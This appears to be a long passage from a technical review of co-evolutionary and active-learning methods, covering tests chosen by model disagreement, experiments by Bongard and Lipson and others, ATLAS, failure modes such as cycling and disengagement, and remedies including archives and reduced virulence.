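Tests chosen at random, rather than for disagreement, can find errors that all the models share. When the loop in the example finishes, four strings remain untested, including 010, where the shared error is. Testing one of the four at random exposes the error a quarter of the time, and testing two exposes it half the time. In a larger problem where all the models are wrong on the same 1% of inputs, 100 random tests have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and 300 have a 95% chance. Random testing is therefore a practical way to find common errors, but finding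 rare ones takes many more tests.

### Noise that looks like disagreement

Seeking disagreement can also select tests from which there is nothing to learn. Suppose that the hidden system answers 101 by tossing a coin, and that two models predict yes and two predict no. The test has the maximum score, so the loop runs it and gets a yes, then runs it again and gets a no. Every model has now been right once and wrong once on 101, so the models remain evenly split and the test keeps its maximum score. The loop can keep choosing this test indefinitely, whereas an ordinary test loses its value once the answer is known.

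Freund and colleagues do not address this problem in their proofs. They list noisy answers and probabilistic outcomes among the extensions still to be worked out, and suggest larger committees and more refined definitions of disagreement.

One such refinement is to let the models predict probabilities, then subtract the average uncertainty in each model's prediction, which represents chance, from the total uncertainty about the outcome. If every model gives 101 a 50% probability of yes, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's prediction also has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the difference is 0 and the test has no value. If half the models instead give yes a probability of 90% and the other half 10%, the total is still 1 bit, but each model's prediction has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the models, which a test can reduce.

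*Targeted Active Learning for Probabilistic Models* (2022) describes a method by Riis and colleagues that applies query by committee to numerical results. Each model predicts the average result of an experiment, and the method picks the experiment for which these predictions differ most between models. This is also the most informative experiment when the models' uncertainty and the noise in the results both follow bell curves and the noise is equally strong in every experiment.

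If the noise is stronger in some places than in others, the spread of the predictions is no longer enough. For bell curves, the information in a result is:

information in bits = ½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + variance between models / variance of the noise)

Suppose the models' predictions for one experiment have a standard deviation of 5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The result gives about 0.16 bits of information. For another experiment, the standard deviations are only 1 for the predictions and 0.1 for the noise, and the result gives about 3.3 bits. Choosing experiments only by the spread of the predictions would favor the first, which gives about a twentieth as much information.

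Le Ly and Lipson (2014), in *Optimal Experiment Design for Coevolutionary Active Learning*, brought information theory into the co-evolution of equations and experiments. They scored experiments by the "surprisal of the mean", calculated from the competing models' predictions. Surprisal measures how unexpected an outcome is. An outcome with probability *p* has a surprisal of −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so a one-in-eight result has 3 bits. With this score, their system needed 21% fewer experiments than the baselines, reliably recovered complex equations from fewer than 32 observations, and was particularly effective with noisy data. On real measurements of concrete strength, it reached 96.1% of the performance of ordinary passive learning with 16.6% of the data.

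Separating noise from disagreement requires an accurate estimate of the noise. If the models treat a real pattern as noise, the tests that could reveal it will get a low value and the pattern will stay undiscovered. The search will keep selecting noisy tests if the models underestimate the noise. Repeating a test shows directly how much its results vary, but each repetition uses a trial that could have gone to a new test.

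### What more varied models can repair

Greater variety helps when the models could express the right answer but all give the same wrong one. A test scores above 0 if even one model disagrees with the rest. That model may be right, because the oracle determines the answer rather than a vote of the committee. In the example, a fifth model that fitted the record and accepted 010 would have made that string a candidate test.

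However, a test on which only one model disagrees with the rest may have to wait. If the models are equally likely, such a test has an expected yield of 0.47 bits of information with ten models and only 0.08 bits with a hundred. Tests that split the models more evenly will come first, and if they use up the budget, the shared error will remain.

A single population can supply varied models. In *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression Performance with Physical Constraints*, Medina and White (2023) form a committee from equations that make different trade-offs, typically between accuracy and simplicity. A short equation and a long one may fit the same few measurements but diverge elsewhere, so the next experiment can test them where they disagree. Medina and White also require the equations to obey known physical constraints, and found that this improved the equations when data were very scarce.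 Such constraints reduce variety, but if the physics is right, they exclude only wrong models.

Adding more models of the same kind does little to expose an error with a common cause. If ten models were each wrong on 10% of questions for unrelated reasons, all ten would be wrong together on about one question in ten billion. But if a common cause makes every model wrong on the same 5% of questions, they will all be wrong together at least 5% of the time, however many models there are. Using more varied models also can't correct an oracle that gives wrong answers, because the loop will discard the models that were right.

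Widening the model format, for instance with a larger library of operations or an extra variable, may let the loop produce a rival model that the old format ruled out. But it also admits many more wrong models that fit the same evidence, so the loop needs more tests to separate them. If all 256 rules for three-bit strings are allowed, the loop can find any error, but it needs the answers for all eight strings to rule out every wrong model.

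## How well has the method worked on hidden systems?

Bongard and Lipson tried their estimation-exploration algorithm on string-classifying machines, gene networks, a robot that differed from its simulator, and a damaged robot. All of these hidden systems were simulated, so the researchers could compare each model with the true system. The algorithm beat at least one alternative in every study, but only the study of string-classifying machines rewarded tests for making the candidate models disagree.

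### String-classifying machines

For this study Bongard and Lipson generated 30 random machines with ten states each. The goal was a model that classified all 1,024 ten-bit strings correctly. They ran three methods 40 times on every machine:

- the full algorithm, which chose each new string by the disagreement between two models
- the same algorithm with random strings instead of evolved ones
- an ordinary genetic algorithm that had the right answers to all 1,024 strings from the start (the batch method)

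The random-string version is the most useful control, because it differs from the full algorithm only in how it picks strings. The full algorithm needed significantly fewer queries to find a perfect model on 21 of the 30 machines, and the two versions did not differ significantly on the other nine.

The full algorithm needed about 200 queries, roughly a fifth of the 1,024 answers that the batch method used. This comparison may overstate the saving, because the researchers gave the batch method all 1,024 answers and did not test it with fewer. On 14 of the machines, the full algorithm also took significantly less computation to find a perfect model, measured by the number of times it ran a model on a string. Part of that saving was automatic, because the batch method ran every model on all 1,024 strings, while the full algorithm used only the strings it had collected so far. But the version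 with random strings had the same advantage and still always needed more computation than the batch method, so the full algorithm's gain came from how it chose strings.

The method still had room for improvement. A ten-state machine's table has 20 entries with ten possible values each, and each state either accepts or rejects, so there are about 10<sup>23</sup> possible machines. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining machines, 77 answers would be enough to identify the right one.

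### Why the balance of answers mattered

In their paper on automata, Bongard and Lipson compared the algorithm with evidence-driven state merging, then the strongest family of methods for this task. State merging starts with a large, tree-shaped machine that reproduces every known answer. It then merges pairs of states wherever the known answers allow, beginning with the merge supported by the most evidence. It learns from a fixed set of strings, which were random in this comparison.

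The comparison covered 3,720 random machines with 4 to 32 states, and every method got the same number of labelled strings. The estimation-exploration algorithm was the most accurate on the smallest machines and about level with the best of its rivals on the larger ones. With random strings, it did worse than every rival on all but the smallest machines. One of those rivals was another evolutionary method that also learned from random strings, so Bongard and Lipson concluded that their own search for models was the weaker of the two, a weakness the algorithm had made up for by choosing better strings.

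State merging appeared to catch up with co-evolution on larger machines because of how the benchmark generated them. The standard method for generating random machines produces large ones that mostly accept between 40% and 60% of strings, so a random sample contains many accepted and many rejected strings. Other machines are far less balanced. One well-known example accepts only 2.4% of strings, so collecting 100 accepted strings by random sampling would take about 4,170 queries.

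Bongard and Lipson therefore built 15 more machines that accepted between 10% and 50% of strings. State merging generally did well on the machines that accepted closer to half of the strings, but needed much more data for the rest. The estimation-exploration algorithm did well across the whole range once it had enough labelled strings. On an eight-state machine that accepted 10% of strings, with 204 labelled strings, its models averaged 93% accuracy on the remaining strings, against 62% for state merging.

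A model that rejected every string would score about 90% on this machine. State merging scored much lower, and the estimation-exploration algorithm scored only slightly higher. The share of perfect models is a more demanding measure, and on the 3,720 random machines the algorithm found perfect models more often with evolved strings than with random ones.

The algorithm did not explicitly reward finding the rarer answer. But two models can disagree about a string only if one of them predicts the rarer answer, and once the models are partly accurate, that prediction is right more often than chance. Each rare answer then improves the models, which makes the next one easier to find. On the 32-state machines, the evolved strings produced a more even mix of answers than random strings did.

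Disagreement may not account for the whole gain in this paper. Bongard and Lipson suspected that evolved strings would tend to be longer than random ones, and that longer strings reveal more because they take the machine through more states. They had not checked either idea. If both are right, testing long strings might produce part of the gain. Length can't explain the result on the 30 ten-state machines, though, because every string there had ten bits.

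Well-chosen strings were also not enough on their own. In a trial on one eight-state machine, the full algorithm, which limited models to 16 states and preferred small ones, had a perfect model after 93 answers. A version that allowed up to 80 states and had no preference for small models never found one.

### Gene networks

The gene study covered 80 simulated networks of five or ten genes. In half of the networks, two genes regulated each gene, and in the other half, every gene regulated every other. Tests scored well if they produced intermediate gene levels in the model, rather than disagreement. Bongard and Lipson ran each method 30 times on every network. The full algorithm used 55 tests per run, the version with random tests used 56, and the batch method used 100 random tests.

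Evolved tests produced more accurate models than random tests only in the largest and densest networks, where all ten genes regulated one another. A gene with many regulators is more likely to end at its minimum or maximum, so random tests on these networks often produced uninformative results, and evolved tests did so less often. In the smaller or sparser networks, random tests were informative enough.

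The batch method did worst on all four kinds of network, although it had nearly twice as many test results. Its populations tended to settle on poor models after a few generations and then stop improving. Adding the results one at a time kept changing what counted as a good model, which seems to have prevented this. Random tests added one at a time also beat the batch method, so most of the advantage came from adding results gradually. Without the random-test control, that advantage would have looked like a benefit of evolving the tests.

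### Simulated robots

The robot studies used a simulated four-legged robot controlled by a small neural network with 68 adjustable numbers. A test was a setting of those numbers, scored by how far the robot walked in the best available simulator. The models were altered versions of the simulator, scored by how well they reproduced the sensor readings from the target robot's trials.

In the first study, the target differed from the original simulator in the masses of its nine body parts and the delays of its eight sensors. At first, the target walked about half as far as the simulator predicted. After about five trials, the gap was no longer significant. After 20 trials, the target walked as far as it did with controllers that a genetic algorithm had evolved directly on it over 600 trials. Those controllers averaged 5.3 metres.

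Over 50 runs, the final simulators usually got the sensor delays right but got most of the masses wrong. They were still accurate enough for designing a working gait, which is easier than describing the robot correctly. Reducing the number of trials also took a lot of computation, since 20 rounds could involve nearly 700,000 simulated runs.

In the second study, the target robot was subjected to one of 13 changes, including a half-failed sensor, a lost lower leg and sloping ground. The algorithm had ten trials to identify the change and find a new gait. In ten of the 13 cases, the robot walked significantly further on the tenth trial than on the first. For the lost lower leg, evolving controllers directly on the damaged robot took more than 1,500 trials, and the robot walked only half as far.

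Recovery depended heavily on whether the format of the models could describe the change. The robot recovered from nine of the ten changes that the format could describe exactly. No available model could fully describe the other three, and the robot improved significantly in only one of those.

### Did disagreement cause the gains?

| Hidden system | What made a test score well | Control with random tests? | Result |
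|---|---|---|---|
| String-classifying machines | Disagreement between models | Yes | Fewer queries on 21 of 30 machines |
| Gene networks | Genes predicted to end between their limits | Yes | More accurate models only for the largest, densest networks |
| Robot unlike its simulator | Distance walked in simulation | No | 20 trials matched 600 trials of direct evolution |
| Damaged robot | Distance walked in simulation | No | Significant recovery in 10 of 13 cases |

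Only the first row is evidence for choosing tests by disagreement. The robot studies show that repeatedly correcting a simulator and designing gaits in it takes fewer trials than evolving gaits on the robot itself. They can't show whether the choice of tests mattered, because they had no control in which the simulator learned from other tests. Bongard and Lipson argued that rewarding distance would also produce informative tests, since each round started from new random controllers and would tend to find a different gait. That is plausible, but they did not compare rewarding distance with rewarding disagreement.

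More recent experiments isolate the choice of tests by keeping the candidate models fixed. Cao and colleagues compared ways of choosing experiments on 182 cases in which several equations fitted the first observations. Each method had the same candidates, the same noise settings and eight queries. Choosing experiments where the candidates' predictions disagreed identified the right equation in every case, with a median of one query. Random choice took a median of three and left some cases unresolved. Choosing by disagreement also did better than spreading the experiments out evenly and better than choosing those that would best pin down uncertain numbers in the equations, so its advantage didn't come only from having a sensible plan.

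*Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) reports a similar but smaller simulation. Four variables form a chain, and eight candidate models differ in which variables influence which. Each test involves intervening on one variable and recording what happens to the others. With no noise in the results, choosing tests by disagreement between the models took an average of 1.50 rounds to find the right model and never more than two, while choosing tests at random took an average of 2.24.

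Both experiments started with the right model among the candidates. They are good evidence that disagreement is an efficient way to choose between existing models, but a full loop also has to produce the right model.

### A physical robot that models its own body

Bongard and Lipson planned to move from simulated robots to physical ones, and in 2006 a team at Cornell University, where both worked, published an experiment with a physical robot. This time the team chose tests by how much the candidate models disagreed about the outcome.

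The robot had four legs and eight motorised joints, but the program had no information about how the parts fitted together. It kept 15 candidate models of the body, each consistent with the robot's movements so far. It then searched for the motor command for which the models' predictions differed most, and the robot carried it out. After 16 such actions, the program used the best model to plan a way of walking.

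The team compared the full method with two controls that used random actions. One control alternated between acting and modelling, like the full method, and the other performed all 16 actions before any modelling. All three methods used about 250,000 simulations per run. The team then shortened one leg and repeated the comparison.

| Measure (30 runs per method) | Chosen by disagreement | Random, one at a time | Random, all at once |
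|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right body plan | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Average error of the best model | 7.3 cm | 9.7 cm | 9.6 cm |
| Average error in the shortened leg's length | 2.2 cm | 4.6 cm | 5.6 cm |

With only 30 runs each, the difference between 13 and 8 successes could easily be chance. The differences in average error are much too large to be chance, given how little the results varied between runs. Before the damage, the two controls did about equally well, so alternating between acting and modelling gave no benefit at that stage unless the actions were also well chosen.

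Even the best method got the body plan wrong in 17 of 30 runs. The damage test was easier because every run started from a good model of the intact robot and only the sizes of the parts could change.

The team also used disagreement to decide which run to trust. Runs whose final models disagreed less tended to have more accurate models, but there were many exceptions. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. The team picked the run whose models agreed most, and its best model had the right body plan. The program used that model to plan 30 gaits, which consistently moved the real robot forward, though not always as far as predicted.

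A year later, researchers at Cornell extended the approach to differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. Their program produced readable equations for four simulated systems and two real ones.

### ATLAS

*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to cognitive science, where researchers try to work out how a person or animal learns from rewards. The hidden systems were two simulated learners that repeatedly chose between two options and sometimes received a reward. The first, a Q-learning agent, keeps a running estimate of each option's value. The second, a leaky actor-critic, tracks its recent rate of reward and strengthens its preference for a choice that does better than that rate. Its preferences also fade slowly over time.

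An experiment in ATLAS is a table that specifies which options will pay out on each trial. The models are small neural networks trained with a penalty on unnecessary internal variables, so that people can read them as diagrams of what influences what. In each cycle, the system trains networks with different penalties and picks two that may explain the data in different ways. It starts from random tables and flips one entry at a time, keeping each change that increases the disagreement between the two networks. After 128 such searches, the table that produces the most disagreement becomes the next experiment.

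The learners' choices are partly random, so the disagreement score has to avoid rewarding noise. Each network simulates some behaviour, and the program calculates how probable that behaviour is according to each network:

disagreement = ½ × [(L<sub>AA</sub> − L<sub>AB</sub>) + (L<sub>BB</sub> − L<sub>BA</sub>)]

Here L<sub>AB</sub> is the average logarithm of the probability that network B gives to behaviour simulated by network A. If both networks give each of two options a probability of 50%, the score for that choice is 0. If one gives the first option a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, the score is about 2.5, using base-2 logarithms.

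The resulting experiments differed from those researchers usually design. To distinguish a slow learner from a faster one, for example, the program rewarded one option for a while, then both, then only the other, and then went back through the same stages. It also withheld a reward at moments when the two learners would react differently.

Éltető and colleagues ran ATLAS eight times on each learner, for 100 cycles per run. They compared it with random rewards and with a design that researchers in the field commonly use, in which each option's chance of paying out drifts gradually. They then fitted new networks to the data from each method and judged them in three ways:

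- **Predicting behaviour:** 100 ATLAS experiments gave nearly the same accuracy on held-out tests as 1,000 random ones.
- **Recovering the structure:** After 100 experiments, all eight ATLAS runs had found the correct diagram for each learner. Random experiments took 1,000 to do as well. The expert design also took 1,000 for the Q-learning agent, and it never reached that level for the actor-critic.
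- **Matching the internal states:** For the Q-learning agent, 100 ATLAS experiments did as well as 500 random ones. ATLAS was about level with the expert design on this learner and significantly better on the actor-critic.

Overall, ATLAS needed between a fifth and a tenth as many experiments as random testing. If anything, the comparison on behaviour favoured the expert design, because the 1,296 held-out experiments used gradually drifting rewards, as that design did.

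The benefit did not depend much on the special networks. When Éltető and colleagues used ordinary recurrent networks to choose the experiments, the results were slightly worse, but most of the differences were not significant. With only eight runs per version, they could have missed a modest effect. Both main controls used designs that did not depend on the data, so the results don't show how choosing experiments by disagreement compares with other adaptive methods.

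ATLAS has so far worked only with two simulated learners, both of which its networks could represent correctly. Éltető and colleagues point to earlier work in cognitive science in which random experiments beat chosen ones, because the choices relied on models of the wrong form and covered only a narrow range. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) proves that testing can stay restricted in this way indefinitely. In its example, one experiment helps to estimate a number that the models already contain, and another would reveal a mechanism that they all leave out. The models always predict that repeating the first experiment will give a little more information and that the second will give none. A program that always picks the experiment its models predict will be more informative therefore never runs the second one.

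## What goes wrong when models and tests evolve against each other?

Co-evolution selects for high scores against the current opponents (subjective fitness) and relies on true quality (objective fitness) rising with those scores. The two can diverge in several ways.

These failures are easy to see in the numbers game, a toy problem that Watson and Pollack devised in 2001. In Cartlidge's version, models and tests are both strings of 100 bits, and the string with more 1s wins a contest. A string's objective fitness is its number of 1s. Its subjective fitness is the share of contests it wins against a few random opponents, with a draw counting as half a win. The algorithm uses only the contest results, though an observer can also count the 1s.

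### The Red Queen effect

Suppose every model and every test has 50 1s, and whichever has more 1s wins a contest. All contests are draws, so every model scores 50%. The models still score 50% if both sides improve to 90 1s or decline to 20. If the models improve to 60 while the tests improve to 70, the models' score falls to 0% even though they are better than before. This is called the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

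A graph of fitness over time is therefore a poor measure of progress. Hillis could measure progress independently by running his best network on every possible list, but few problems allow that. For other problems, Cliff and Miller devised a chart in 1995 that shows how the best individual of each generation performs against the best opponent from every earlier generation. Steady progress appears as wins over all the older opponents, and cycling appears as alternating bands of wins and losses. Cartlidge found that the charts can be ambiguous and recommends using them alongside other measures.

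### Cycling

One example is the task of deciding whether a string of 149 bits has more 0s or more 1s. A model that always answers "more 0s" is right about exactly half of all strings, but it scores 100% if the current tests all have more 0s. Tests with more 1s then spread because the model fails them, and its score falls to 0%. A model that always answers "more 1s" replaces it and scores 100% until tests with more 0s spread again, but the winning model's accuracy over all possible strings stays at 50% throughout.

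Pagie and Mitchell report in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* that earlier attempts to co-evolve models and tests for this task generally produced such swings. In this example, models lose an ability because no current test checks for it. Cycling can also arise when there is no ranking from best to worst, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every choice loses to another.

### Disengagement

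If five models in the numbers game have 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 ones, tests with about 50 ones can separate the better models from the worse ones. Tests with 70 ones beat all five, so every model scores 0 and the best is no more likely to reproduce than the worst. Tests that are too easy also remove the best model's advantage, because all five models beat them.

Rewarding tests for making models fail pushes models and tests towards this state. When most models already fail most tests, the few tests that some models pass are the only informative ones, but they score lowest and so leave the fewest offspring.

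Cartlidge produced disengagement by giving the tests an advantage. Mutations in the tests wrote a one three times out of four, while mutations in the models wrote zeros and ones equally often. In a typical run, both sides improved at first but were disengaged from about generation 250 to generation 500. Without selection during that period, they drifted back to what mutation alone produces, about 50 ones for the models and 75 for the tests. When the tests' mutations wrote a one nine times out of ten, the two sides typically disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered. Real problems often have a similar imbalance. For example, finding lists that a poor sorting network can't sort is much easier than building a good network.

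Even when a test is chosen because the models disagree about it, their errors can still be nearly equal. Suppose four models predict that a quantity will reach 10, 40, 70 and 100, and the hidden system then returns 5,000. The models disagreed widely, but their errors are 4,990, 4,960, 4,930 and 4,900, which differ by less than 2%. If their errors on earlier tests were around 1 or 2, the new errors will dominate any average that includes them.

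### Overspecialisation

Suppose there are two sorts of test, in equal numbers. Model A passes all the tests of the first sort and 20% of the second, or 60% overall. Model B passes 80% of both. If the current tests are all of the first sort, A scores 100% and B scores 80%, so selection favours A, even though it is the worse model overall.

Cartlidge gives the example of tennis players evolving against opponents with slow reactions. Hitting the ball harder wins every match, so the players may keep gaining power while losing accuracy and stamina. They would then do badly against an all-rounder.

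### How much does a fixed hidden system help?

Bongard and Lipson expect a fixed hidden system and a permanent record of its answers to prevent cycling and make overspecialisation temporary. Most of the protection against cycling comes from the record. Models cycled on the 149-bit task even though the correct answer for each string, whether it has more 0s or more 1s, is also fixed.

Even with a permanent record, a model that fits 18 of 20 recorded answers can replace one that fits 17 but passed some tests that the new model fails. While the record stays the same, such replacements can't lead back to an earlier model, because each one must raise the score. New answers can change the ranking, but each one counts for less as the record grows.

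The argument about overspecialisation is weaker. Bongard and Lipson report that their models often generalised well, and credit this to later tests that "break" models that had specialised too early. In a typical run, after only two rounds, a model fitted to two seconds of a system's behaviour also reproduced some of the swings in the next three seconds. They did not run a comparison to show that the later tests caused the models to generalise. Later tests also do not reliably expose an error that all the models share.

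A fixed hidden system offers no protection against disengagement. It can even cause it, by returning an answer far from everything the models predicted.

### Shelving hard tests

To deal with disengagement, Bongard and Lipson introduced "managed challenge", which sets hard tests aside until the models can use them. These tests go into a test bank with the hidden system's responses, so the trials are not wasted.

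After each estimation phase, the program checks whether the best model's average error on the tests in use is below a threshold. If it isn't, the program moves the newest test into the bank. The program then tries adding each banked test to the tests in use. If the average error stays below twice the threshold, it keeps that test in use permanently and evolves the models again without running a new trial. It evolves a new test only if no banked test qualifies.

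For example, suppose the threshold is 1 and the best model has an average error of 0.8 on nine tests. Adding a banked test on which its error is 9 would raise the average by 0.82, to 1.62, so that test returns. Adding one on which its error is 15 would raise the average by 1.42, to 2.22, so that test stays in the bank.

Bongard and Lipson compared evolved and random tests, each with and without the bank, in 60 runs per version. In one experiment, the program started with the form of the equations and had to find five missing numbers. Evolved tests with the bank gave the most accurate models on average, but the results without the bank varied so much that the difference was not clear. In another experiment, the program started with the numbers and had to find the equations. Evolved tests with the bank gave significantly more accurate models than any other version. They also needed fewer trials,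 because each test that returned from the bank took the place of a new one.

The bank filled much faster with evolved tests than with random ones. Models that were still quite inaccurate could often account for the results of random tests, which suggests that those tests were too easy to improve the models much.

These results come from a single hidden system, and the averages leave out models whose errors grew without limit. Bongard and Lipson also warn that if the threshold is too low, every test goes into the bank and the models learn little. They used 0.1 for finding the numbers and 1 for finding the equations.

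### Looking for milder disagreement

Zykov and colleagues extended this by changing which tests the program looks for after a failure. If a new test makes the models' error rise too much, the program puts the test in a bank and restores the models and tests from the last successful round. It then looks for a test that produces about half as much disagreement as the one that failed. If the failed test scored 8 for disagreement, for instance, the target is 4, and a test that scores 4.5 is fitter than one that scores 7. After a success, the program brings back the easiest test in the bank or, if the bank is empty, again looks for as much disagreement as possible.

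The method assumes that disagreement indicates difficulty. Zykov and colleagues checked this by evolving 300 models on one test and generating 500 random second tests. For each second test, they measured how much the ten best models disagreed, evolved the models further with that test added, and then reset them. At this early stage, at least, the more the models had disagreed about a test, the less accurate they tended to be after evolving with it.

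There is little evidence that the remedy works. In ten runs on a simulated double pendulum that always sought the most disagreement, the error on past tests grew enormously while accuracy on unseen tests did not improve. Zykov and colleagues show only one run of the new method, lasting 16 rounds, in which the error on past tests rose and then fell as the models began to predict new results. This run cut the target more sharply, to a hundredth of its previous value after each failure. On a different system, they tried a simpler version that searched longer for a test that divided the models after a success and more briefly after a failure. It needed slightly fewer trials than random testing, but hardly differed from a version with a fixed search time.

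### Rewarding tests for winning less often

Another approach is to stop rewarding tests for defeating as many models as possible. In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock based this approach, which they called reduced virulence, on natural parasites. A cold spreads through contact between people, so it benefits from leaving its host well enough to go out. In the method's original form, a test scored highest when models won 25% of their contests with it.

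Cartlidge later replaced this rule with an adjustable curve:

test fitness = 2x / λ − x<sup>2</sup> / λ<sup>2</sup>

Here x is the test's number of wins divided by the most wins of any current test. Fitness is highest when x equals λ, which is set between 0.5 and 1.

| Wins compared with the most successful test (x) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
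| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

Suppose the most successful test defeats eight of ten models and λ is 0.75. A test that defeats six models has an x of 0.75 and a fitness of 1, while the one that defeats eight has a fitness of 0.89.

In the numbers game, this setting kept the two sides engaged throughout typical runs, even when the tests' mutations produced a 1 nine times out of ten. But it could not re-engage the two sides once they had disengaged. When every test beats every model, x is 1 for every test, so all the tests have the same fitness whatever λ is. The two sides then re-engage only by chance, and Cartlidge found that λ made no difference to how long this took.

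Reducing virulence can also make results worse. Cartlidge ran a version of the game in which a single population played against itself, so it could not disengage. The strings averaged 99.1 ones with λ at 1, 94.8 with λ at 0.75 and 75.1 with λ at 0.5. The harsher reward produces better results when the two sides are well matched. Cartlidge therefore tried adjusting λ automatically, lowering it when the scores in the population became too alike. This method reached about 99 ones in the same game, but on sorting networks it did no better than a fixed, reduced λ.

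The sorting experiments used networks with 45 exchanges to sort lists of 13 numbers. Cartlidge and Bullock found that reduced virulence helped most when populations had 25 members, and helped less as populations grew. This fits the explanation, since a small population is more likely to lose every contest. In Cartlidge's later runs with randomly mixed opponents, tests rewarded only for winning did not significantly beat random lists until populations reached 100.

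Reducing virulence and adding variety have different effects. Cartlidge compared reduced virulence with resource sharing, which splits one point among all the individuals that beat an opponent, so rare abilities earn more. In a game where models had to match tests that could come up heads or tails, ordinary scoring led to cycling. Resource sharing ended the cycling, but the models split into two groups, one prepared only for heads and the other only for tails. Each group won often enough to survive, so the population stopped improving. With virulence reduced to λ = 0.5, the models evolved to handle both heads and tails, with or without resource sharing.

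### When do evolving tests beat ordinary evolution?

Hillis's published results left open whether evolving tests are better than tests that merely vary. Pagie and Mitchell made that comparison on the 149-bit task. Their models were cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of the three cells on either side. The row starts as the test string, and the model is right if every cell ends up with the value most cells had at the start. This is hard because the majority depends on all 149 cells, but each cell's update uses only seven.

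The simplest models always give the same answer. Better ones look for a long block of identical bits and spread it over the row, which works on up to about 72% of hard strings, those with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The best models send signals along the row so that distant parts can affect each other.

Pagie and Mitchell placed 900 models and 900 tests on a grid and ran each version 100 times:

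| Where the tests came from | Runs that found a signalling model |
|---|---|
| New random strings in every generation | 2 |
| Evolved proportions of 1s, with the bits in random order | 23 |
| Fully evolved strings | 86 |

The middle version helps separate two effects. Evolving only the proportion of 1s lets the tests become harder as the models improve. Evolving whole strings also produces traps, such as a long block of 1s in a string that is mostly 0s. These traps defeat models that rely on blocks, which would otherwise perform well enough to take over the population.

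The traps also caused overspecialisation. The best signalling models were right on 76% of hard strings on average when whole strings evolved, but on 80% when only the proportions evolved. Fully evolved tests were therefore much better at getting the search past a mediocre design, but somewhat worse at refining the design that replaced it. One response would be to switch to more typical tests late in a run, but Pagie and Mitchell did not try this.

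All three versions used a grid, so comparing them doesn't show whether the layout mattered. Pagie and Mitchell cite earlier work by Pagie and Hogeweg in which the same kind of model cycled when the populations were constantly mixed, but found good solutions when individuals stayed near their neighbours. On a grid, different designs can survive in different places, so a test that defeats one design does not immediately spread through the whole population. *Investigating the Success of Spatial Coevolution* (Williams and Mitchell, 2005) found that co-evolution on a grid did far better than other grid-based methods on a simple function-fitting problem. It linked this to lasting variety among the models and to tests that target the models' weaknesses.

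But a grid doesn't always help. In Cartlidge's sorting experiments, it seemed to make disengagement worse, because the descendants of a test kept meeting the descendants of the same network and could specialise in defeating them. Reduced virulence then helped at every population size Cartlidge tried, up to 225. Pagie and Mitchell built a similar safeguard into their scoring. A string that a model misclassified scored more if it was further from an even split of 0s and 1s, and so easier to classify. A string with 100 ones scored about 50 times as much as one with 75. Their success may therefore depend on limiting the difficulty of the tests as well as on the grid.

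### Treating each test as a separate goal

Adding up a model's passes can hide a rare ability. Suppose model A passes tests 1, 2 and 3, model B passes tests 1 and 2, and model C passes only test 4. C has the lowest total and will probably die out, even though it is the only model that passes test 4.

Pareto co-evolution avoids this by treating each test as a separate goal. One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one, and the algorithm removes only dominated models. A dominates B, but no model dominates A or C, so A and C survive.

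De Jong and Pollack (2004), in *Ideal Evaluation from Coevolution*, showed that a fairly small number of tests can be enough for this comparison. Whenever one model does better than another on some possible test, their "complete evaluation set" contains a test that shows this. In the example, tests 1, 3 and 4 form such a set. Test 3 shows where A beats B and C, test 1 shows where B beats C, and test 4 shows where C beats A and B. A set for *n* models never needs more than n(n − 1) tests, so 90 are enough for ten models, even if there are billions of possible tests.

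Finding the right 90 tests is difficult. De Jong and Pollack's algorithm approximates the set by favouring tests that reveal differences between models. The algorithm kept improving on all the underlying skills in problems where the methods they compared it with overspecialised.

Cartlidge lists practical drawbacks of Pareto co-evolution. The comparisons take a lot of computation, and the set of models that no other model dominates can become very large and stop changing. At the end, someone still has to choose which model from that set to use.

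### Keeping past opponents

An archive of past opponents is the most direct remedy for cycling, because it penalises models for losing old abilities. The simplest archive holds only the best opponent from the previous generation. Floreano and Nolfi used the best from each of the last ten generations, and Rosin's "hall of fame" keeps the best from every generation. New individuals face some opponents from the hall of fame and some from the current population.

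Cartlidge reports that the hall of fame has improved results on several problems, but that co-evolution gradually turns back into ordinary evolution as the archive grows. If a pool holds 25 current opponents and one champion from each past generation, the current opponents make up half the pool after 25 generations but only 5% after 475. By then the opposition hardly changes, and the search can get stuck at a local optimum again. Olsson slowed the archive's growth by admitting only individuals that beat every current and archived opponent. One side stays frozen until the other produces such an individual, which also gives more time to the side with the harder task.

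### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used an archive to evolve programs written by a language model. The programs play Core War, a 1984 game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer. They share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, and any program can overwrite another's instructions. A program wins by making its opponents crash while it keeps running. The programs are one another's tests, and the simulator is the oracle.

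At each moment of a battle, the surviving programs split a fixed amount of fitness equally. If two programs fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. Kumar and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random starting positions.

The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the first programs and then mutated existing ones by rewriting them to try to improve them. To keep the search varied, Kumar and colleagues sorted programs into a grid by how much memory they used and how many processes they started. A new program had to beat only the program in its own cell. When they removed the grid and kept a single best program, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

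The first experiment used fixed opponents, with a separate search against each of 294 programs written by people. For 283 of the 294, at least one evolved program won or tied. But on average, a single evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% of them. Most had overspecialised, learning to defeat their own opponent and little else.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the search in rounds. In each round, they evolved a new program against the champions of earlier rounds and added the winner to those champions. They started 96 runs from different human-written programs and varied how many past champions each new program had to face. They tested the results against 317 held-out human-written programs.

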